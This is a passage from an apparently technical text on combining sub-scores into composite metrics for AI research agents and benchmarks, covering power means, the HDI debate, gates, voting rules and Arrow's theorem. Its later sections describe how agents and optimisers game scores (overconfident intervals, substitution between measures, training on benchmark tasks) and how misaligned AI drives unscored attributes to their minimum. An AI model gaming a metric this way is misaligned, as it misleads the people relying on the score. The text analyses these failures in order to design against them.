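The rate now depends on the current levels, and the lower a sub-score is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further loss in it. Method P from the running example has an accuracy of 0.95 and a robustness of 0.20. With equal weights, a small gain in its robustness raises the composite 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as much as the same gain in accuracy. For Q, which scores 0.60 on both, the two gains have the same effect, and for R a gain in robustness has only half the effect of one in accuracy.

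The rate also changes as the sub-scores change. If P's robustness falls from 0.20 to 0.19, its accuracy must rise from 0.95 to 1.00 to compensate. Accuracy cannot go any higher, so it cannot offset any further loss. With the arithmetic mean, the same rise in accuracy would offset a loss of 0.05. The geometric mean's weights still set constant rates of exchange, but between percentage changes instead of points. With equal weights, a small percentage loss on one sub-score always cancels the same percentage gain on another.

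Both rules belong to a family called power means:

M = (w₁s₁^r + w₂s₂^r + … + wₙsₙ^r)^(1/r)

The derivative with respect to sᵢ is wᵢ(M/sᵢ)^(1−r), which gives

Tᵢⱼ = (wᵢ/wⱼ) × (sⱼ/sᵢ)^(1−r)

With r = 1, the formula is the weighted sum. As r approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest sub-score. Economists usually describe this family by its elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which is infinite for the sum, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the lowest sub-score. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, notes that 1/σ can also be read as an aversion to inequality between the components.

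The table shows scores for the three methods with equal weights. The last column shows how much a small gain in P's robustness is worth relative to the same gain in its accuracy.

| r | Rule | P | Q | R | Robustness relative to accuracy, for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.600 | 0.583 | 0.567 | 1 |
| 0.5 | – | 0.552 | 0.583 | 0.555 | 2.2 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.498 | 0.583 | 0.543 | 4.75 |
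| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.395 | 0.582 | 0.522 | 22.6 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.200 | 0.550 | 0.400 | Infinite |

Q's score hardly changes until the last row because its sub-scores are nearly equal. P loses first place to Q once r drops below about 0.82 and falls behind R below about 0.54, so a modest reduction in compensability moves P from first to last.

When the composite is the minimum sub-score, no gain on the other sub-scores can make up for a loss on the lowest one, and losses on the others do not change the composite as long as they stay above the lowest. The weights have no effect. The rule also discards most of the measurements, so a method with 0.30 for accuracy, 0.20 for robustness and 0.30 for reproducibility would tie with P.

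A team can choose r much as it chooses weights, by asking for trade-off rates, but it also needs a rate at a point where the scores are unequal. Suppose the team would trade accuracy for robustness one for one when the two are equal, but would want a gain of 0.03 in accuracy for each 0.01 of robustness lost when accuracy is 0.8 and robustness is 0.2. Then 4^(1−r) = 3, so r is about 0.21, which is a little more compensatory than the geometric mean.

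### The dispute over the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) compares countries on life expectancy, schooling and income per head. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which publishes it, used the arithmetic mean of the three sub-scores until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean. The change set off a long argument about which trade-offs an index should allow.

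Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), two UNDP officials, argue in *Measuring Wellbeing* that a high score on one component should partly make up for a low score on another. More education or money can help a person with a disability to communicate, but access to education means little to someone who is starving. They also mention that the geometric mean has a technical advantage, since multiplying a component by a constant never changes the rankings. Under the other power means, doing so changes the component's relative weight.

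Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, asked what the new formula implied about the value of life. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculates how much extra income makes up for one year less of life expectancy. The calculation is easy to repeat from the bounds of the 2010 index, which were 20 and 83.2 years for life expectancy and $163 and $108,211 for income, with income on a logarithmic scale. If L is life expectancy and Y is income per head, a year of life is worth

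- about 0.103 × Y with the arithmetic mean
- Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20) with the geometric mean

With the arithmetic mean and these bounds, an extra year of life expectancy is worth about 10% of annual income in every country. In Zimbabwe, where income was $176, that came to $18. With the geometric mean, the logarithm is close to zero because $176 is barely above the floor. Life expectancy in Zimbabwe was about 47 years, so the formula values an extra year at about $0.50, close to the $0.51 given by Ravallion (2012) in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. A policy that raised incomes there by $0.52 a head and shortened lives by a year would have increased the country's score. In the richest countries, a year was worth about $9,000, over 17,000 times as much, although incomes were only 460 times as high. Ravallion adds that the new index values extra schooling at many times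 its economic return.

Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. In this view, societies also value other things, so it is a mistake to read the trade-offs as the value of a life, and the large differences only indicate that income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that every composite has trade-offs, whatever it measures, and that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs. Ravallion seems right, because an institution that defends imperfect substitution cannot also call it a mistake to calculate the rates of substitution.

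Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, proposes returning to the arithmetic mean, so that an extra year of life adds the same amount to the index in every country. The arithmetic mean also makes it possible to calculate how much of a country's score comes from each component. Fleurbaey defends the geometric mean by distinguishing how good life is in a country from how urgently the country needs help. He argues that an extra year of life is better with a decent income and education, so it should add more to Italy's index than to Zimbabwe's. On his view, priority for poorer countries belongs in a separate formula that combines the national scores and gives more weight to the low ones. UNDP has not published such a formula.

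Fleurbaey's argument explains why the values should differ, but it cannot justify valuing a year of life at $0.51, because that figure depends heavily on the income floor. Klugman and Kovacevic describe the floors as subsistence values, below which they would not expect a society to survive. But Anand identifies the income floor of $163 as Zimbabwe's own income in 2008, so it was the lowest figure in the data. *Augmented Human Development* reports that UNDP later lowered the floor to $100. Ignoring a change in the price base, the lower floor would have raised the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe from about $0.50 to $3.70.

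The same sensitivity affects research scores. In the previous section, a team considered moving the zero point for accuracy to 0.20, the level of a trivial method. P, Q and R would keep their order under the arithmetic mean, but under the geometric mean Q would score 0.548, P 0.496 and R 0.464, so R would drop from second place to last. Results below the new zero would also have negative sub-scores, for which the geometric mean is useless. For the same reason, the geometric mean does not work with z-scores, or with anchored scores unless the builder sets negative ones to zero.

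Ravallion proposed using an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty instead, which raises each sub-score to a power r between 0 and 1 and averages the results. This is a power mean without the outer root, so it gives the same rankings and trade-off rates as the power mean with that r, but each component's contribution no longer depends on the others. With r = 0.5 and the 2010 bounds, a year of life in Zimbabwe would be worth about $3. *A reconsideration of the tradeoffs in the new human development index* starts by requiring that trade-offs be imperfect and derives an index that produces the same rankings as Chakravarty's.

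Later work did not settle which formula is better. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI has more sensible rankings. According to *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, the competing formulas rank countries in mostly the same way. Rodríguez likewise reports that the change lowered Africa's average from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average, a small difference compared with the drop from $18 to $0.51. As with sensitivity analysis, a builder can learn very little about the trade-offs in a formula from finding that the rankings are similar.

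### Thresholds, gates and penalties for imbalance

Builders can also use a gate to limit how far a strong sub-score makes up for a weak one. A gate sets the composite, or one term of it, to zero when a sub-score falls below a minimum level, called the threshold. The energy check in the chemistry loop was a gate. Gates suit requirements that a result either meets or doesn't, such as whether a proof is valid. Many research measures are continuous and noisy, however, and a gate on one of these can turn a small difference near the threshold, which may be noise, into a large difference in the composite.

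Suppose a composite is the arithmetic mean of the three sub-scores, with a gate at a robustness of 0.25. A method with P's accuracy and reproducibility scores 0.617 if its robustness is 0.250, and 0 if it is 0.249. If the robustness test has a standard error of 0.02, a method whose true robustness is exactly 0.25 fails half the time, and one whose true robustness is 0.23 passes about one time in six. Progress below the gate also doesn't change the score, so a method whose robustness rises from 0.05 to 0.20 still scores zero. The same problem arose when StoreBench capped its business score, and the model in training learned nothing from its first attempts.

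A ramp avoids the sudden jump of a strict gate. The builder could multiply the mean by a factor that rises from 0 at a robustness of 0.15 to 1 at 0.25, which would give P a score of 0.300. But on the ramp, an error of 0.01 in P's robustness moves the composite by about 0.06, compared with 0.003 for the plain average. A narrower ramp is closer to a strict gate and amplifies noise even more.

The geometric mean also has a gate at zero, because a single sub-score of 0 makes the whole composite 0. In Anand's example, the three sub-scores are 0.5, 0.4 and 0. If the first rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean goes from 0.3 to 0.4, but the geometric mean stays at 0. UNDP had justified the change of formula partly by saying that no component's changes should go unnoticed. For its Gender Inequality Index, which also uses geometric means, UNDP replaces a share of 0% women in parliament with 0.1%. Anand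 asks why it should not be 0.01%. With the other sub-scores in the example at 0.5 and 0.4, replacing the zero with 0.001 gives a composite of 0.058, while replacing it with 0.0001 gives 0.027.

Low scores above zero also cause problems. If one of three sub-scores could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03, their geometric mean is uncertain by a factor of 1.44, whereas a range of 0.59 to 0.61 changes it by about 1%. Fleurbaey thinks critics exaggerate the problem. If the other two sub-scores are 0.5, each 0.01 gained on the weak one adds less than 0.03 to the composite, as long as the weak one is at least 0.02. That is still up to nine times the effect in an arithmetic mean, and AI agents often score close to zero on hard research tasks. Fleurbaey says some sensitivity is unavoidable, because a rule that gives priority to improving weak scores must be highly sensitive to changes in them.

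A penalty for imbalance lowers the composite when the sub-scores lie far apart. The obvious version, the mean minus the standard deviation, has a serious fault because it can penalise a pure improvement. It gives reasonable-looking scores of 0.560 for Q, 0.397 for R and 0.292 for P. But if P's accuracy improves from 0.95 to 1.00 and nothing else changes, its score falls to 0.289, because the gap between accuracy and robustness widens. A search could therefore raise the composite by making the method less accurate. Before using a penalty, a builder should check that raising any one sub-score never lowers the composite.

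Mishra and Nathan (2018), in *A MANUSH characterisation of HDI*, make this condition, monotonicity, one of six that an index should satisfy. They propose to replace the geometric mean in the HDI with a score based on the distance from the ideal, where every sub-score is 1:

D = 1 − √(average of (1 − sᵢ)²)

It gives Q 0.583, R 0.535 and P 0.495, the same order as the geometric mean and nearly the same values. A zero on one sub-score does not make the composite zero, and in Anand's example D rises from 0.27 to 0.32. But the trade-off rate is now the ratio of the shortfalls, (1 − sᵢ)/(1 − sⱼ). For P, a gain in robustness raises the score 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as much as the same gain in accuracy, so improving a sub-score that is already close to 1 hardly raises the composite. That would suit a project that needs good all-round methods, but not one in which the last percentage point of accuracy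 is the scientific result.

### STEMBENCH

The benchmark STEMBENCH combines several of these devices. Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems*, give AI agents twelve problems from particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience and score them with the measures each field uses to compare its methods. They report every score next to two reference scores, one from a baseline that uses no knowledge of the field and one from a reproduction of a published expert method.

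Each sub-score in the composites must lie between 0 and 1 before it is weighted, so a component with a weight of 0.2 can never add more than 0.2, however extreme the raw measurement. The MinervaScore had no such limit, which is why its stability component could dominate at the top of the scale. A high sub-score can still make up for a low one within these limits, so Avanesyan and colleagues add further defences against what they call component substitution.

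In one problem, the agent receives a simulated polarised spectrum for each pixel of an image of the Sun and uses it to estimate 11 physical quantities, such as magnetic field strength. It also submits a program that calculates the spectrum from those quantities. The sub-score R measures how close the estimates are to the true values, and F measures how closely the program reproduces the observed spectra from the estimates. A good F does not guarantee a good R, because a weak field that fills the whole pixel can produce nearly the same signal as a strong field in part of it.

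Avanesyan and colleagues include F through √(RF), the geometric mean of R and F. If F were added on its own in a weighted sum, an agent could earn credit for matching the spectra with the wrong physics. With R = 0 and F = 0.9, √(RF) is 0, while an equally weighted average would be 0.45. With R = 0.1 and F = 0.9, √(RF) is 0.3 and the average is 0.5, and a small gain in R raises √(RF) nine times as much as the same gain in F. A version of the problem with real observations also has a sub-score S for the spatial structure of the agent's maps, which is included as √(RS).

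A geometric mean on its own would be very sensitive to luck near zero. An accidental R of 0.01 combined with an F of 0.9 gives √(RF) = 0.095. To prevent this, the grader compares the agent's skill on each physical quantity with that of at least 1,000 worthless submissions, such as random or shuffled predictions. Skill below the 95th percentile of these, t, counts as 0. Skill s above t counts as (s − t)/(1 − t), which rises from 0 at the threshold without a jump. The drawback is that a slightly useful method can score the same as a useless one.

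Other gates affect only one term. If the agent's program crashes, F is 0, but the agent keeps its credit for R, which also counts separately. The benchmark also multiplies F by a factor between 0 and 1, based on tests of whether the program follows the physics it is meant to implement. Within R, a strength can still make up for a weakness, because R is a weighted sum of scores for magnetic quantities (0.5), thermodynamic quantities (0.3) and velocities (0.2). Avanesyan and colleagues thus limit compensation where they expect one component to stand in for another and use an ordinary weighted sum elsewhere.

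In a particle-physics problem, the agent estimates the strength of a Higgs boson signal and gives an interval around its estimate. The score depends on how wide the intervals are and how often they contain the true value. Narrow intervals are more informative, but an agent can make any interval narrow by overstating its certainty. The score guards against this with an asymmetric penalty for intervals that contain the true value too rarely, so narrow intervals that often miss it score worse than wider ones that contain it. The best model average on this problem was 0.48, below the expert score of 0.687.

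Avanesyan and colleagues dropped the composite score for an early neuroscience task that combined three operations on simulated brain activity: identifying the type of model that had produced it, predicting its response to an intervention, and recovering hidden parameters. They made each operation a separate task because a high score on one could mask failure on another, and the later results show how much the composite could have hidden.

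| Model | Identifying the model type | Predicting the response | Recovering parameters | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Opus 5 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Expert method | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Opus 5 is the best model on two of the three tasks, but its plain average is lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro's and about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A geometric mean would be no fairer, since Opus 5 would score zero. Separating the tasks only partly solves the problem, because the benchmark still reports an average for each field. Gemini leads neuroscience with an average of 0.32 over five tasks, and its perfect score on identification accounts for 62% of that. Over the other four tasks, Opus 5 would lead with 0.18 to Gemini's 0.15.

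The results also show that a score of 0 gives little information about a submission. Of 288 runs by eight models, 88 scored exactly 0. The harness separately records whether each submission was complete and reproducible. Of the 88, 15 were, 17 were not, and 56 had no recorded verdict. On the solar problem with real observations, four of the eight models averaged exactly 0, so the score cannot rank those four or show which of them came close. Avanesyan and colleagues therefore report validity next to the score. They have not yet tested whether domain experts who don't know the scores would rank the submissions in the same order as the formulas.

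## Combining rankings instead of scores

All the rules so far use the size of each sub-score, so their composite scores depend on scales, zero points and extreme values. A builder can instead use only the order in which each measure ranks the results. Rescaling a measure, taking its logarithm or moving its zero point then has no effect, because the order stays the same. Seconds, dollars and expert grades can be combined without a common scale. Extreme values also have less influence. For example, the stability component that could dominate the MinervaScore could do no more than rank a strategy first on stability.

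Rules that combine rankings treat a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.5. Munda and Nardo, who recommend such rules, acknowledge this loss of information.

### Borda count and pairwise majority

The Borda count turns each measure's ranking into points and adds up the points over all measures. With n results, the best on a measure gets n − 1 points, the next n − 2, and so on down to 0. The table applies the count to methods P, Q and R. The last column gives the totals after a search has added two weak methods, S and T, whose sub-scores for accuracy, robustness and reproducibility are (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) and (0.20, 0.30, 0.20).

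| Method | Accuracy | Robustness | Reproducibility | Total | Total with S and T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| R | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| S | – | – | – | – | 4 |
| T | – | – | – | – | 1 |

P comes first among the three original methods, as it did with the plain average. Ranking alone does not penalise P's very low robustness, because P is last on that measure and would get the same 4 points whether its robustness were 0.59 or 0.

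With S and T in the comparison, Q wins. Q and R each gain 3 points from each newcomer because they beat both on every measure. P gains only 2 points from each because it beats them on accuracy and reproducibility but not on robustness.

Nothing about P or Q has changed, so the reversal violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two results depend only on how each measure orders those two. Changing the scores of existing results can also cause a violation. If S and T were already in the comparison but had robustness scores of 0.10 and 0.05, P would beat them on that measure too and would lead Q by 10 points to 9. An automated research system produces most of the results its outputs are ranked against, so a run of failed candidates could determine which of the good ones ranks first.

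Pairwise majority avoids this by comparing two results at a time. One result beats another if it is better on more measures. P beats Q and R by two measures to one, and Q beats R by two to one. S and T cannot affect these comparisons, so P stays first. A result that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner. Munda and Nardo advise using rules that always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Borda count does not always do so, since it put Q ahead of P once S and T had entered.

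If the measures have different weights, one method beats another when the measures that rank it higher have more total weight. Accuracy and reproducibility put the three methods in the same order, so P wins as long as robustness has less than half the weight, and R wins once it has more. With the weighted sum, P lost first place when robustness had a weight of 0.360. The majority rule is less sensitive to the exact weights, but here it can't give robustness a moderate influence, because robustness has no effect on the ranking below half the weight and fully determines it above half.

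Pairwise majority can also produce cycles. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM, a public suite of language-model evaluations. On questions about formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and output length, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. They searched over sets of three metrics and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

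A search loop that replaces its current candidate whenever a new one wins on two of three measures can end up worse on all three. For example, it could move from (0.60, 0.60, 0.60) to (0.61, 0.61, 0.30), then to (0.62, 0.30, 0.31) and finally to (0.30, 0.31, 0.32). Each new candidate beats the previous one on two measures, but the last scores about half as much as the first on all three.

In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) offer eight voting rules for benchmarks, including Borda and several based on pairwise majority. One of them, the threshold rule, favours systems with the fewest last places. It would choose Q in the example, with or without S and T. To test how much each rule depends on which other systems are present, they took 30 systems from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, started with two at random, and added the rest one by one. Over 50 repetitions,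 the additions changed the existing order about 8.0 times per run under Borda and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which subtracts each system's pairwise defeats from its victories. They never changed it under the arithmetic mean, because a system's mean score does not depend on the other systems.

### Outranking with a veto

Outranking methods add a limit on how badly a result may lose on a single measure. Bernard Roy developed the first of them, ELECTRE I, in France in the late 1960s. As Bouyssou explains in *Outranking Methods*, one result outranks another if it meets two conditions:

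- The measures on which it is at least as good carry at least a set share of the total weight, the concordance level.
- It does not trail on any measure by more than that measure's veto threshold.

The weights act as votes rather than trade-off rates, and changing them matters only if it changes which groups of measures reach the concordance level.

Suppose the three measures have equal weights and only robustness has a veto. With a concordance level of 0.6, two measures are enough for one result to outrank another, unless the veto applies. On robustness, P scores 0.40 below Q and 0.60 below R, and Q scores 0.20 below R. ELECTRE I then selects a shortlist in which no result outranks another, and for every result left out, the shortlist contains one that outranks it.

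| Veto threshold for robustness | Outranking relations | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | P over Q, P over R, Q over R | P |
| 0.50 | P over Q, Q over R | P, R |
| 0.30 | Q over R | P, Q |
| 0.10 | None | P, Q, R |

With a veto threshold of 0.30, P no longer outranks Q, but Q does not outrank P either, because Q is better on only one of the three measures. The veto therefore does not exclude P. To do that, a team needs a gate, which tests the level of a sub-score instead of its distance from a rival's. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.50, R reaches the shortlist even though Q outranks it, because P outranks Q but not R.

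A veto threshold of 0.20 on every measure would have stopped the loop described above, where each step lost at least 0.30 on one measure. Losses just below the threshold could still accumulate, because the loop compares each candidate only with the current champion.

Later ELECTRE methods also allow for noise. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, compare two options on four criteria, each scored out of 10. The first option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 against 8.100, but raising the second option's 7.3 to 7.5 would reverse the order. The outranking method ignores differences of up to 1, counts differences between 1 and 2 partly against the lower-scoring option, and counts differences of 2 or more fully. The claim that the second option is at least as good as the first then has a support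 of 0.90, and the reverse claim has 0.75. Raising the 7.3 to 7.5 changes neither figure. (The paper prints 0.80 for the first figure, but its four terms add up to 0.90.) A veto threshold of 3 rules out the claim that the first option is at least as good as the second, because the first trails by 3.1 on the last criterion.

Figueira and colleagues acknowledge that ELECTRE methods are unsuitable if every option needs a score. They also note that in most of these methods, adding an option can reverse the order of two existing ones, even though each pairwise test compares only two options.

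Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, rank one result above another only if it is no worse on any measure. They compared the speed and final performance of three algorithms for training neural networks on eight test problems, and left a pair of algorithms unranked whenever one was faster but the other performed better. This avoids choosing a winner arbitrarily, but an automated research loop that keeps only one candidate would still need another rule to choose between unranked ones.

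### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this kind must have some such fault. Suppose there are at least three results and at least two measures, and the rule uses only the measures' rankings. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** it always returns a complete ranking without cycles, though ties are allowed.
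- **Weak Pareto:** if every measure puts A above B, so does the final ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the final order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single measure always prevails over all the others.

Few builders would give up the Pareto condition or let one measure decide everything, so they have to choose which of the other three conditions to drop. The Borda count violates independence, and pairwise majority can produce cycles. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores, because the sum uses magnitudes, but those magnitudes need a common scale.

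In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) identify independence as the condition that benchmarks like HELM violate. HELM ranked models by mean win rate, the share of rival models that a model beats, averaged over the tasks. Without ties, this gives the same order as the Borda count.

They then measured how much irrelevant changes could alter the rankings in real benchmarks. A benchmark's diversity is how much the order of the models differs between its tasks. Its sensitivity is the largest change they could produce in the final ranking without changing the order of the ranked models on any task. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random labels. For eleven that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones.

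More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagreed strongly (a diversity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1), 54% of all pairs of models could switch order, compared with 12% on SuperGLUE, which had a diversity of 0.13.

In averaged benchmarks, adding random labels to a task works like lowering its weight, because it shrinks the differences between models on that task. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most damaging changes, so their figures measure how far a ranking could move rather than how far it usually does.

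### When the rankings fit together

*Beyond Arrow* gives up universal domain instead, on the grounds that real metrics do not produce every possible combination of rankings. One sufficient restriction is single-peakedness, which means that the models can be arranged in a line so that, for every metric, they rank progressively lower in each direction from that metric's top model. The economist Duncan Black proved that pairwise majority then has no cycles if the number of metrics is odd. It also meets Arrow's other conditions.

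On questions about human ageing, for example, one version of GPT-4 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gives the shortest output. The rankings are single-peaked with the second version of GPT-4 in the middle, and it ranks above each of the other two models on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues tested for single-peakedness in HELM's MMLU results, using 83 sets of models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations, or 40.9%. The share was 99.0% for metric sets that measured only accuracy, but the four accuracy metrics were near-duplicates that differ mainly in how strictly they match the text of an answer. For metric sets that included run time or output length, the share was 33.1%.

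The next table shows results for single subjects with three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Majority ranking without cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The 99.94% is less encouraging than it looks. The ranking is consistent mostly because two nearly identical accuracy metrics usually outvote the efficiency metric. Also, 60 of the 83 model sets contained only three to five randomly chosen models, and the condition held less often in larger sets, so a research loop with hundreds of candidates would be a much harder case. On OpenML, another collection of benchmarks, only 4 of 80 datasets met single-peakedness or either of two alternative conditions, although 40 still had a consistent majority ranking.

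A consistent ranking can also be a poor one. The rankings of P, Q and R are single-peaked when the three are placed in that order, but majority voting still puts P first.

### Training on the benchmark

A developer can also raise a model's rank by training it on the benchmark's data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates the fewest tasks a developer would have to train a given model on for it to rank first. It assumes that the model then gets a perfect score on those tasks and that nothing else changes. The table gives the median number of tasks across all models for MMLU (22 models) and for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (4,507 models).

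| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under the arithmetic mean, raising one task from 0.30 to 1.00 makes up for trailing by 0.07 on ten others. Under mean win rate, a large lead on a task counts for no more than a narrow one, so the developer has to manipulate many more tasks. Pairwise majority also ignores the size of a lead, but winning half the tasks is always enough, and the typical model needed the full half.

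These medians describe typical models, most of which start far from the top. The protection is weaker for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models would reach first place under the mean by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority.

HELM's builders originally chose mean win rate because their tasks used different metrics. In 2025, they used mean score for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, because win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to small differences in scores. Gordienko and colleagues keep the set of models fixed in their calculations, so they do not count adding models as a way to manipulate the ranking. A developer who can enter extra models could change a mean win rate without training on any task, just as adding S and T moved Q ahead of P.

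## Why an optimiser trades one measure for another

An automated search doesn't have to plan which scores to raise, unlike a developer who rigs a benchmark. It keeps whatever changes raise the composite, and it finds easy gains more often than hard ones. The result is substitution, in which the changes it keeps raise an easy sub-score instead of a harder one, or lower the harder one while raising the easy one.

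### Gain per unit of cost

With a limited budget, an optimiser does best to put its next unit of effort into the sub-score with the highest value of

wᵢ × (rise in sᵢ) / (cost of that rise)

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 0.3 and robustness 0.4, and an hour of computing adds either 0.0100 to accuracy or 0.0025 to robustness. An hour on accuracy then adds 0.003 to the weighted sum, and an hour on robustness adds 0.001, so the optimiser works only on accuracy, although robustness has the larger weight. The builder would have to give robustness more than four times the weight of accuracy to change this. Halving the computing time needed to raise a sub-score has the same effect as doubling its weight, so the weights alone are not enough to predict which sub-score an optimiser will work on.

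Improving one measure can also lower another. Suppose a search starts from method Q, which scores 0.60 for accuracy, 0.60 for robustness and 0.55 for reproducibility. The search can repeat an edit that adds 0.05 to accuracy and takes 0.03 from robustness. The table shows where it stops if it keeps only edits that raise the equally weighted composite.

| Rule | Edits kept | Accuracy | Robustness | Composite at start | Composite at end |
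|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.583 | 0.637 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.583 | 0.596 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Geometric mean without robustness | 8 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.574 | 0.742 |

Every edit raises the arithmetic mean by 0.02/3, so the search continues until accuracy can go no higher. The geometric mean depends on the product of accuracy and robustness, which rises from 0.360 to 0.384 over four edits and then falls. After eight edits the product would be back at 0.360, so the end point of the arithmetic mean search has the same geometric mean as Q. The minimum stays at 0.55 after one edit because reproducibility is the lowest sub-score, but a second edit would lower the minimum to 0.54. In the last row, robustness is not in the formula, so the geometric mean does not protect it.

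Substitution is not always harmful. A team that would gladly give up 0.03 of robustness for 0.05 of accuracy should welcome all eight edits. The edits do harm if the score omits something the team values, if its trade-off rate differs from the team's, or if the accuracy figure rose without the method becoming more accurate in use. Changing the weights can correct a wrong trade-off rate, but it can discourage false gains only under certain conditions, and it cannot restore an omitted measure.

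### When the score omits something of value

Economists first analysed this problem in studies of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers by their students' test results. Such pay might make teachers work harder, but they might also spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost C that rises faster the more the worker does. The employer benefits from all the tasks but has only noisy measures of some of them. In a case with two tasks, the worker puts in efforts t₁ and t₂, and the employer can measure only the first. The employer pays a fixed sum plus α for each measured unit, and the worker increases t₁ until the added cost of another unit would exceed α. The worker also does some of the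 unmeasured task without extra pay, as many teachers would.

If the tasks compete for attention, more work on one makes the other more tiring. Each extra unit of t₁ then displaces k = C₁₂/C₂₂ units of t₂, where the subscripts denote second derivatives of the cost. The employer gains the value of one unit of the measured task, B₁, and loses k units of the other, each worth B₂. Without noise, the best pay rate is therefore

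α = B₁ − kB₂

If both tasks are worth 1 per unit and k is 0.8, the employer should pay only 0.2 for a measured unit. If k is above 1, the employer should penalise measured output. If the worker dislikes risk, noise in the measure moves the best pay rate closer to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use an extreme case to explain why many contracts contain no bonus. A homeowner can measure how quickly a builder finishes but not how carefully the builder works, and the job is worthless without some care. They assume that the builder can give each hour of attention to speed or care, and will work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Any bonus for speed would move all the builder's attention to speed. A penalty for speed would make the builder ignore it and work fewer hours. With neither a bonus nor a penalty, the builder doesn't mind how the time is divided and will follow the homeowner's instructions,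 so a fixed wage is best.

The conclusion fails if the tasks help each other. With k at −0.5, each unit of the measured task adds half a unit of the unmeasured one, and the best rate rises from 1 to 1.5. The problem also disappears if the employer can measure every task accurately, and it shrinks if different workers can do the measured and unmeasured tasks.

A research loop has no equivalent of the fixed wage, because without a score it would keep edits at random. But Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe how an employer who cannot reward an activity can instead forbid the activities that compete with it. The energy check in the chemistry loop worked similarly, since it ruled out saving force calculations by stopping too early.

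In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine how bad the outcome can become. In their model, people value L attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Because resources are limited, beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. An AI system raises a score that depends on only some of these attributes.

Their first theorem is that when such a system reaches a steady state, every attribute left out of the score is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could lower one slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the score, and improve the score. The argument works for any score that always rises with its components, so changing the weights or switching to the geometric mean would not help.

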